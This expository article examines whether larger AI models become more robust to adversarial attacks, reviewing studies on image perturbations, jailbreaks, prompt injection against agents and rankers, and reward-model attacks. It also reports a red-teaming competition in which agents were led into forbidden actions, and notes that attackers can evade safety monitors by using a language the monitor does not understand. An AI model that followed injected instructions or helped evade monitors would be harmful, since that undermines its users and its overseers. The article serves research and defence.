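# Adversarial robustness and scale: why more capable models stay easy to attack

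## Ability, motivation and what an attack measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The best-known failures come from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker takes a picture that the classifier sorts correctly, changes the pixels by amounts too small for most people to notice, and gets a confident wrong answer. Similarly, a well-chosen string of text can make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, give out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold.

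Many weaknesses of AI systems have shrunk with scale, meaning more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training data and more training computation, but vulnerability to attack has persisted. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger language models without safety training are not consistently harder to attack than smaller ones. This result is hard to fit into a common way of thinking about AI safety, which sorts problems by whether they come from a lack of ability or from the wrong aims.

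### Ability and motivation

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system can therefore still make mistakes. For example, it might buy apples for an operator who prefers oranges because it believes the operator likes apples. Better knowledge would prevent this mistake without making the system any more aligned. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system.

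Evaluators can use a version that leaves that question open. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, unless background conditions were unfavourable, and a propensity as a tendency in the model's behaviour. A model may be able to explain how to develop a biological weapon and still have a strong propensity to decline.

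Under this division, a safety property is capability-like if it depends on what a model knows or can do, and motivation-like if it depends on what the model tries to do. Scale adds knowledge and skill, so capability-like properties should improve as models grow. Motivation-like properties won't necessarily improve, because a model can use added skill to pursue a bad aim as well as a good one.

Alignment researchers sometimes take the prediction to its extreme by imagining a system far more capable than any person at everything and asking which present worries would remain. Such a system would not misunderstand what people want, since it could answer any well-posed question about human values. Unsafe exploration, the damage that a learning system does while it tries things out, would also disappear. Some of the trouble that systems have with unfamiliar conditions would probably disappear too.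 The system would still lack some knowledge, but it would have an accurate sense of its own weak points, including how vulnerable it is to adversarial inputs. That awareness would let it take precautions but would not by itself make it hard to fool.

Extra ability removes a problem only when the system's existing aims give it a reason to use that ability on the problem. Avoiding harmful side effects therefore does not belong on the list, although it has appeared there. A very intelligent system will probably work out that an action has a harmful side effect, but it may not refrain. A system built only to make paperclips might understand that people regard human extinction as a side effect to avoid, and carry on anyway. Unsafe exploration is different because it gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable agent has its own reason to find a safer method.

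The thought experiment also leaves out the order in which a system gains abilities. A system could learn to do a dangerous task before it learns to do it safely. Even being better than a human at safety may not be enough if human-level care would have been far from adequate.

Some evidence suggests that the division tracks a real difference between models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reduced 26 chat models' results on twelve ability tests to one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on various safety tests. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. For sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user favours, it was −67%, with scores arranged so that higher meant safer. More capable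 models therefore tended to know more about ethics but also to defer more to the user's opinion. Both correlations were nearly the same when training compute replaced the capability score. The models came from different developers who used different fine-tuning methods, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of scale. Ren and colleagues also warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity where nobody has measured it.

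Later work on motivation reaches similar conclusions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that general capability is largely independent of the propensity to behave safely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale. Test results can still reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because of propensities such as risk aversion.

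### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err where it would otherwise succeed. A classifier trained on photographs may also do badly on sketches, but researchers call that a natural distribution shift because nobody designed the sketches to defeat it.

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything at all. Someone free to replace the whole picture could swap the dog for a cat, and "cat" would then be the right answer. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, know and spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break it into goals, knowledge and capabilities:

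- The goal may be any error at all, or one error in particular. The makers of a malware detector care about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may care little about the reverse.
- Knowledge runs from white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model with all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and watch the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do.
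- Capabilities include the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. For images a common budget is 8/255 per pixel value, where computers store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. The limit is there to keep the right answer the same before and after.

For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists the attacker's knowledge and budget, and adds computational effort. As *Physical AI* (2026) says of robots and similar machines, success rates cannot be directly compared across threat models or attackers' objectives.

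Three numbers describe the result within one threat model. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and still labels 600 of those 950 correctly after an attacker alters them. Its clean accuracy is 95%, its robust accuracy is 60%, and the attack success rate is 350 out of 950, or about 37%. The attack success rate excludes the 50 pictures that the classifier got wrong from the start. Howe and colleagues explain that if these were included, nobody could tell whether a mistake on an attacked input came from a lack of robustness or a lack of ability.

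Clean accuracy can be much higher than robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The best clean accuracy at the time was about 100%, while the best robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 71%, which they raised to 74%. Even these robust figures may be too high, because a stronger attack could find failures that the tester's attack missed.

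Attacks on language models rarely have such a clearly defined budget. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define prompt injection more broadly in the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Their definition covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted party's prompt, and they call the hidden kind "indirect". To count jailbreaks, Howe and colleagues started from harmful requests that the model refused, added a short string of text to each, and had a second language model judge whether the first now answered.

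### The average and the worst case

Ordinary training aims at average-case performance, meaning performance over inputs as they ordinarily arrive. It looks for parameters that make the following quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f(x),\,y)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $y$ the right answer. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. An attack aims at worst-case performance, performance on the most damaging input that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the corresponding objective in a form that has become standard:

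$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\max_{d \in S} L(f(x+d),\,y)\,]$$

The set $S$ contains every change $d$ within the budget. The attacker picks the most harmful change for each input before the results are averaged.

A tester can estimate a system's average failure rate from a few hundred random inputs, but random sampling is a poor way to find its worst-case failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so they would almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it immediately, which matters most where a single failure can be catastrophic.

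Adversarial training is meant to make the second quantity small. For each batch of training examples, the procedure first attacks the current model. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves all the pixels a little in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats these steps. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered pictures their original, correct labels. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed. If the loss ended up close to zero for every change in $S$, no attack within the threat model could succeed. In practice the search only approximates the maximum, so a defender can train against the attacks it finds and still miss others.

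### A linear example

A simple linear classifier shows how a model can do well on the first objective and badly on the second. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In this example, a positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so there are 3,072 inputs. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01.

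The attacker may change each input by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and wants to push the total down. The best plan is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change moves the total by only about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way, and the total falls by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

A picture of a dog that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46, and the classifier calls it a cat.

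If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and a sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$. The total then moves by about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$, which is 55 times less than when every change pushes the same way. Random noise would need almost 29 times its typical effect to change the label of the same picture from dog to cat. Someone could test a million noisy copies of the picture and find nothing wrong. The ratio between the two effects is $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the size of the picture and reaches 388 at 224 by 224 pixels.

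The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested it on handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong under attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, far more than 8/255, though people can still read such digits easily. The paper also compared training a neural network on random noise with training it on attacks. Without either, attacks fooled the network on 89.4% of digits. Training on random changes of the same size only reduced this to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%, measured against the same simple one-step attack used in training.

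Deep networks are not linear, so the example applies to them only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. But many small changes still add up, and a chosen direction still has a much larger effect than a random one.

### Why robustness tests the division

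Anyone who looks at the misclassified dog will attribute the failure to a lack of ability. The classifier has no motive to get the answer wrong. It labelled the picture correctly before the perturbation, the picture still plainly shows a dog, and the new error is one no child would make. The natural conclusion is that a system fooled by trivial perturbations would not be a true superintelligence, so scaling will solve the problem by itself. Ren and colleagues include this argument among those they collect on both sides.

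The usual definition of a capability fits this reasoning badly. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young word it, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed, barring unfavourable conditions. A classifier that sorts 95% of ordinary pictures correctly meets this definition even if it fails whenever an attacker wants it to, because an input built to defeat it is about as unfavourable as conditions get.

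Ability and motivation are also hard to separate in language models. A successful jailbreak can be described as a failure of ability, in that the model didn't recognise a disguised harmful request, or as a failure of motivation, in that its inclination to refuse was shallow and gave way. The attack success rate is the same under either description.

Tests called "adversarial" also differ in how their results correlate with general ability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 98% between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. The correlation was −42% for robustness to computed perturbations of up to 8/255, and between −28% and −43% for robustness to three kinds of jailbreak. The −42% comes from 63 models that had all gone through adversarial training, so it partly reflects how each developer traded clean accuracy against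 robustness and is only weak evidence of the effect of scale alone. Still, classifiers make plain mistakes on both hard photographs and doctored ones, and only accuracy on the hard photographs rose with general ability.

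## What larger models gain without training against attacks

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need models that differ in little besides size. Such sets are rare because developers usually change the training data and methods along with the size. Howe and colleagues used two families of language models that come in a range of sizes, and measured how often attacks succeeded before the models had any training against them. Comparisons of image classifiers and commercial chatbots cover more models but control for fewer other differences.

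### Language models in graded sizes

The first family, Pythia, consists of ten models trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, so the largest was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. The second family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, is newer and stronger, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

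Each model made three passes over 20,000 ordinary examples of a task, with no attacks among them. There were six tasks, each with two possible answers:

- Spam asks whether an email is spam, and IMDB whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless use pairs of chatbot replies, and ask which one people preferred.
- PasswordMatch asks whether two strings are the same, and WordLength whether the first word of the input is longer than the second.

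Even the smallest Pythia model could do most of these tasks. Its accuracy on Spam, for example, was 98%. The attacks added a short string to the input. The weakest attack tried random strings, while the strongest used the model's parameters to improve a string step by step, separately for each input.

The attack success rate excludes inputs that a model got wrong before any attack, which matters here because initial accuracy varied with size. The smallest Pythia model labelled as few as 86% of film reviews correctly, while the largest never fell below 95%.

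On IMDB, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were not visibly more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and not clearly on Helpful.

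Larger models can be more accurate on a task without being more robust on it. On WordLength, clean accuracy rose from about 88% for the smallest Pythia model to 96% for the largest, but the larger models were no harder to fool. The results on IMDB and Spam are consistent with robustness improving on tasks where larger models are more accurate, since clean accuracy rose with size on IMDB and was already near its ceiling on Spam.

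Size also mattered less in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data mattered too, because Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text, much of it written by larger models.

In one test, attacks did succeed less often with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests to the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5, which had been through safety training, and they think that training explains the result. In their own experiments, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so the same safety training probably achieves more in a larger model. This is an inference, since Alibaba has only partly documented the training. The smallest model is also hard to compare with the rest. It refused only 56% of the requests before any attack, against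 98% for the largest, so the two models' attack success rates cover different sets of requests.

### Attacks that work better on larger models

Two studies from 2026 found attacks that succeed more often on larger models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Reward models score a chatbot's replies during training, and the chatbot learns to give replies that score highly. It can also learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so those weaknesses matter even without an outside attacker.

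The test used three sizes of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse replies. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none had adversarial training. One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the better reply and succeeded if that reply's score rose at all. The others altered the worse reply over up to 512 steps and succeeded if it outscored the better one.

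| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Simple edits to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps chosen with the model's parameters | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The inserted sentence rarely worked, but it worked over four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. On the other attacks, robustness increased from the smallest model to the middle one and then decreased in the largest, so testing only two neighboring sizes would have been misleading. Three models from one family can't establish a general trend, but they do show that larger models aren't reliably more robust.

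*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examined language models that sort documents by how well they answer a query. In most settings, larger models were easier to manipulate. The trend was fairly steady in Google's Gemma 3 family but much more irregular in Qwen3. One attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and less often against every larger one. Another attack became more effective as models got larger in both families.

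One possible explanation is that prompt injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions. A model that understands instructions better is more useful to its user, but also to an attacker who inserts their own. The smallest Qwen3 model shows that being bad at following instructions doesn't reliably protect a model either.

### Image classifiers

Scale has helped more clearly in image classification. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues attacked classifiers of two designs, with 23 million to 965 million parameters and no adversarial training. The pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker had white-box access but could change each pixel value by at most one step of brightness (1/255).

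Every model lost accuracy under attack, but larger models and models first trained on more pictures tended to lose less. Among the models trained on the most pictures, about 300 million, the benefit of size against the stronger of two attacks shrank above roughly 300 million parameters. The attack budget was 1/255, an eighth of the common 8/255. In the linear example above, an attacker with the larger budget can move the total eight times as far, so a gain at 1/255 may not survive at 8/255.

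By contrast, errors on natural distribution shifts and ready-made corruptions kept falling as the models grew. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports results for two sizes of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. Both were trained on the same data, but on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures the smaller one had an average error of 33.3% and the larger one 22.0%.

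A tester can look for the smallest change that fools each model, rather than limiting the size of the change and counting errors. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for 283 networks from about a decade of research, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. More accurate networks needed larger changes, with a rank correlation of 70% between accuracy and the size of the change. The most accurate network needed changes about as large as a smaller, adversarially trained network did, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 22% higher.

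This is the best evidence that ordinary progress brings some robustness. Better networks made the attacker change the pictures more, but the attack still succeeded on every picture and every network. The changes also fell less and less on the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object, so someone might notice the noise and still name the object easily.

These measurements may overstate the robustness of some networks. Linsley and colleagues used an attack with only three steps so that they could test hundreds of networks, and a more thorough search might have found smaller changes that fooled them. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model without adversarial training, a limited search for attacks fooled it 72% of the time, and a wider one fooled it almost always. Accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for scale, because the 283 networks differ in design and training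 data as well as size.

Earlier, smaller studies disagreed about whether more accurate networks are more robust. Rozsa and colleagues attacked eight networks in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), and the more accurate ones were generally more robust, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks and concluded the opposite, that pursuing accuracy alone sacrifices robustness. It also found that networks of the same family have similar robustness, so the choice of families in a study can affect the trend it finds.

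### Old benchmarks and jailbreaks

Scores on some robustness benchmarks improve with scale. Ren and colleagues correlated their capability score for chat models, described earlier, with results on six robustness tests of language models. They also correlated those results with training compute for the 21 of 26 models for which they had an estimate. A positive correlation means that more capable models, or models with more training compute, tended to be more robust.

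| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: reasoning questions collected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++: similar questions with stronger attacks, aimed at newer models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
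| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks using computed strings | −28.4% | −9.2% |

ANLI and AdvGLUE are fixed sets of inputs chosen because they fooled the models of their day, such as BERT. A newer model is therefore tested on old attacks against other models, and nobody searches for its own weaknesses. AdvGLUE's attacks seem to have lost most of their effect and the test to measure ordinary language skill now. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the original questions had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, about the same as scores on the altered ones.

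The age of the attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the jailbreaks in this comparison were also saved attacks developed on other models. The tests also differ in what counts as a failure. A model fails on ANLI and AdvGLUE by giving a wrong answer, which extra ability helps it avoid, but it fails on the jailbreak tests by complying with a harmful request, which a more able model may be just as willing to do.

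The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Among 21 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 43% in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the jailbreak correlations with compute comes close. Among 26 models, the threshold is about 39%, and only the correlation for jailbreaks written by a language model exceeds it. The data give no sign that scale protects against jailbreaks, but they don't establish that scale makes models easier to jailbreak.

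The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may explain Ren and colleagues' −42% for computed image perturbations. This trade-off can be large. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a standard network scored 75.9% on ordinary pictures after normal training and 66.1% after adversarial training.

### Deployed models from different companies

The largest test of commercial models was a public competition in March and April 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in 44 simulated settings such as shopping or handling medical records. Participants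 made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly engaged in every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part in the competition. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares robustness to these attacks with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The R² is 0.097, so differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models did slightly better, but with so few models a relationship this weak could easily be due to chance.

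Comparisons between individual models show that capability and robustness are only loosely related. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded much more often against one than the other. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on ability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. The larger model was more robust within both the Llama and Gemma families, but there was no consistent link between scale and robustness overall. Attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps to complete ordinary tasks, with a correlation of about 50%. Within any one model, however, the number of steps in a task had almost no relationship to attack success. The correlation therefore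 probably reflects some other difference between the models, rather than longer tasks giving an attacker more chances.

Comparisons between companies' models can't isolate the effect of scale, because companies also put different amounts of effort into safety. Scale will look more protective than it is if the companies with the largest models put the most effort into safeguards, and a real benefit of scale may be hidden if some companies release large models with few safeguards. The experiments within one model family avoid much of this problem, but they mostly use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

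UK AISI attributes the differences between deployed systems mainly to developers' effort. Its testers compared two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same evidence, Davies described the gain from capability as slight by comparison and credited the larger gain to targeted investment by the companies. Some of that investment went into separate programs that monitor conversations, so part of the protection lies outside the model. Greater capability can weaken such protection. If a model understands a language or code that its monitor does not, an attacker can use that language or code to make requests the monitor will miss.

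## The view that vulnerability is unfinished competence

The weak effect of scale so far does not prove that robustness is anything other than an ordinary ability. It may be an ability that develops late, and today's models may not have got that far. The argument for this view has three steps:

1. An attack works because the model has learned the wrong features. A person recognises a dog by its head, legs and fur, and a change of 3% in each pixel value leaves all of those in place. A classifier that now answers "cat" must have been relying on something else.
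2. Scale improves what a model learns. With more parameters and more varied data, a model relies less on patterns that merely happened to go with the right answer in its training set.
3. A system with human-level ability should therefore have learned features at least as good as a person's, and should be no easier to fool than a person is.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI set out this argument, though it had doubts about it, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay calls incompetence one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable. Even KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person, struggles with positions that require careful counting. Current systems may therefore offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", and many of their weaknesses may go away once systems are truly intelligent. On this view, vulnerability is also a sign that transformative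 AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) is still decades away.

FAR.AI found this view plausible but was very uncertain. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained. The 20% included the chance of a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, so the chance that growing competence alone would solve the problem in time was lower.

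Part of the doubt came from superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents. Supporters of the view can reply that those programs are superhuman at only one thing, and that robustness may also require generality. But the 22 models in the 2025 competition described earlier were far more general, and people broke every one of them. Supporters can say that these models are not competent enough either, but they could say the same after any failure. They therefore need evidence that ordinary progress is already removing the flaws that attackers exploit.

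### Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

The best evidence of this kind comes from natural distribution shifts. A classifier can do better on sketches simply because it has become better at pictures of every kind, and Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They call it effective robustness, and it is the accuracy a classifier has on unfamiliar pictures beyond what its accuracy on familiar ones predicts:

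$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

$\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures, based on a trend line through 78 ordinary classifiers. Any classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, regardless of its accuracy.

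ImageNetV2, for example, is a second set of photographs that researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Every classifier does somewhat worse on it. The trend predicted that the accuracy of one very accurate classifier, trained using 300 million extra pictures, would drop by 8.6 percentage points. It dropped by 7.5, so the classifier's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

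Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers, including 86 whose developers had used a technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and even that did not always help, since one classifier trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below the trend on ImageNetV2. The gains could be much larger on other tests, reaching 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

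The overall trend may matter more to the argument than the exceptions to it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar pictures often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. Across 219 classifiers tested on ImageNetV2, the R² was 0.996 after rescaling the percentages. In their experiments on smaller pictures, changing a model's size, amount of training data or length of training changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them. A developer can therefore get better results on such unfamiliar pictures by making the classifier more accurate on familiar ones, without any special technique.

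The unfinished-competence view predicts this pattern, but there are exceptions. Miller and colleagues also tested networks that detect tumours in slides of breast tissue. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on unfamiliar data.

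CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on pictures and their captions, was well above the trend line. It can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, by checking which phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models used this way closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural shifts. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, about three years of progress at the time, while average accuracy on the shifted pictures fell slightly.

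CLIP may have succeeded because it learned better features, as the second step of the argument requires, or because its training data covered more kinds of picture. A test on handwritten digits supports the second explanation. CLIP identified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on pixel values, and a search of its training data found almost no pictures like them. If coverage explains most of CLIP's success, the argument is much weaker, because nobody can collect examples of every change an attacker might make.

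### Making mistakes as people do

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether it makes mistakes the way a person would. Vision researchers use two other measures for that.

Shape bias measures how often a classifier goes by an object's shape rather than its texture. Testers use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They count only the pictures for which the classifier names one of the two objects, and calculate how often it names the one with the matching shape. People choose the shape 96% of the time, while most classifiers do so only 20–30% of the time. Attacks that make faint changes to pixels can disturb a texture while leaving the outline intact, so a classifier that goes by shape ought to be harder to fool.

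Error consistency shows whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would produce. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

where $o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time should agree by chance on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of pictures. If they never fail on the same picture, they still agree on 90%, but $\kappa$ is about −0.05. If half of their errors coincide, $\kappa$ is 0.47, and if all of them do, it is 1.

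Shape bias and error consistency with people tend to rise together. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a model with a shape bias of 20.5% had an error consistency with people of 0.066 on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. A model with a shape bias of 81.4% had an error consistency of 0.195, still far from 1.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including silhouettes, sketches and pictures with added noise. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, and the amount of training data had the largest effect. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

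Better models made more human-like errors on only some sets of pictures. On five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and the models' accuracy almost perfectly predicted their error consistency with people. On the other 12 sets, the more robust models' errors were no more human-like. Models can therefore become as reliable as people on distorted pictures without judging them as people do, which weakens the third step of the argument.

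Two years later, Google's *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the most human-like results up to that time. One version of the model, trained on about 4 billion pictures, reached a shape bias of 87%, which closed most of the gap with people. Another version, fine-tuned on higher-resolution pictures, had the highest error consistency with people.

Shape-bias scores need careful reading because they ignore overall accuracy, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out. A model could classify a few pictures by shape, give nonsense answers to the rest, and still get a high score. The paper also found that filtering out fine detail makes vision models behave more like people. A model can therefore become more human-like without gaining general ability.

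Adding a language model also doesn't seem to replace the way a system processes images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) used the images with conflicting shape and texture to test chatbots that accept pictures. The chatbots made similar errors to one another and to the vision components inside them.

### The same models under attack

If natural robustness and resistance to attack both came from better features, the models that do best on unfamiliar pictures should also be harder to fool. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP on both unfamiliar pictures and attacks. The table gives the accuracy of three CLIP models from the paper that share a basic design and increase in size. The attack budget is 8/255.

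| Test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 59.9% | 66.3% | 70.7% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 60.5% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Unaltered photographs that fooled an earlier classifier (ImageNet-A) | 22.8% | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| Attack that can only query the model | 30.5% | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Multi-step attack that uses the model's parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |

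The attacker with white-box access fooled all three models on every picture. Larger models resisted the attack that could only query the model a good deal better, so anyone who ran only that test might conclude that scale was solving the problem.

The median change needed to fool a model did increase with scale, from 0.02% of the brightness range per pixel value for the smallest model to 0.05% for the largest. But the budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of that range, about 60 times what the attacker needed against the largest model, so the increase made no difference to the result.

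CLIP looked less robust to attack than standard classifiers of the same design. One standard network scored 37.7% on ImageNet-R and its CLIP counterpart scored 68.0%, yet changes about a seventh of the size were enough to fool the CLIP version. CLIP's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs may explain some of this difference.

CLIP was also vulnerable to an attack that affects standard classifiers much less. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category on each picture, and CLIP models lost 34.7 points more on average than the standard ones. CLIP responds to written words as well as to the things they name, so an attacker can exploit its ability to read, much as prompt injection may turn a language model's ability to follow instructions against its user. These cases fit the argument poorly because the weakness comes with an ability the model has gained.

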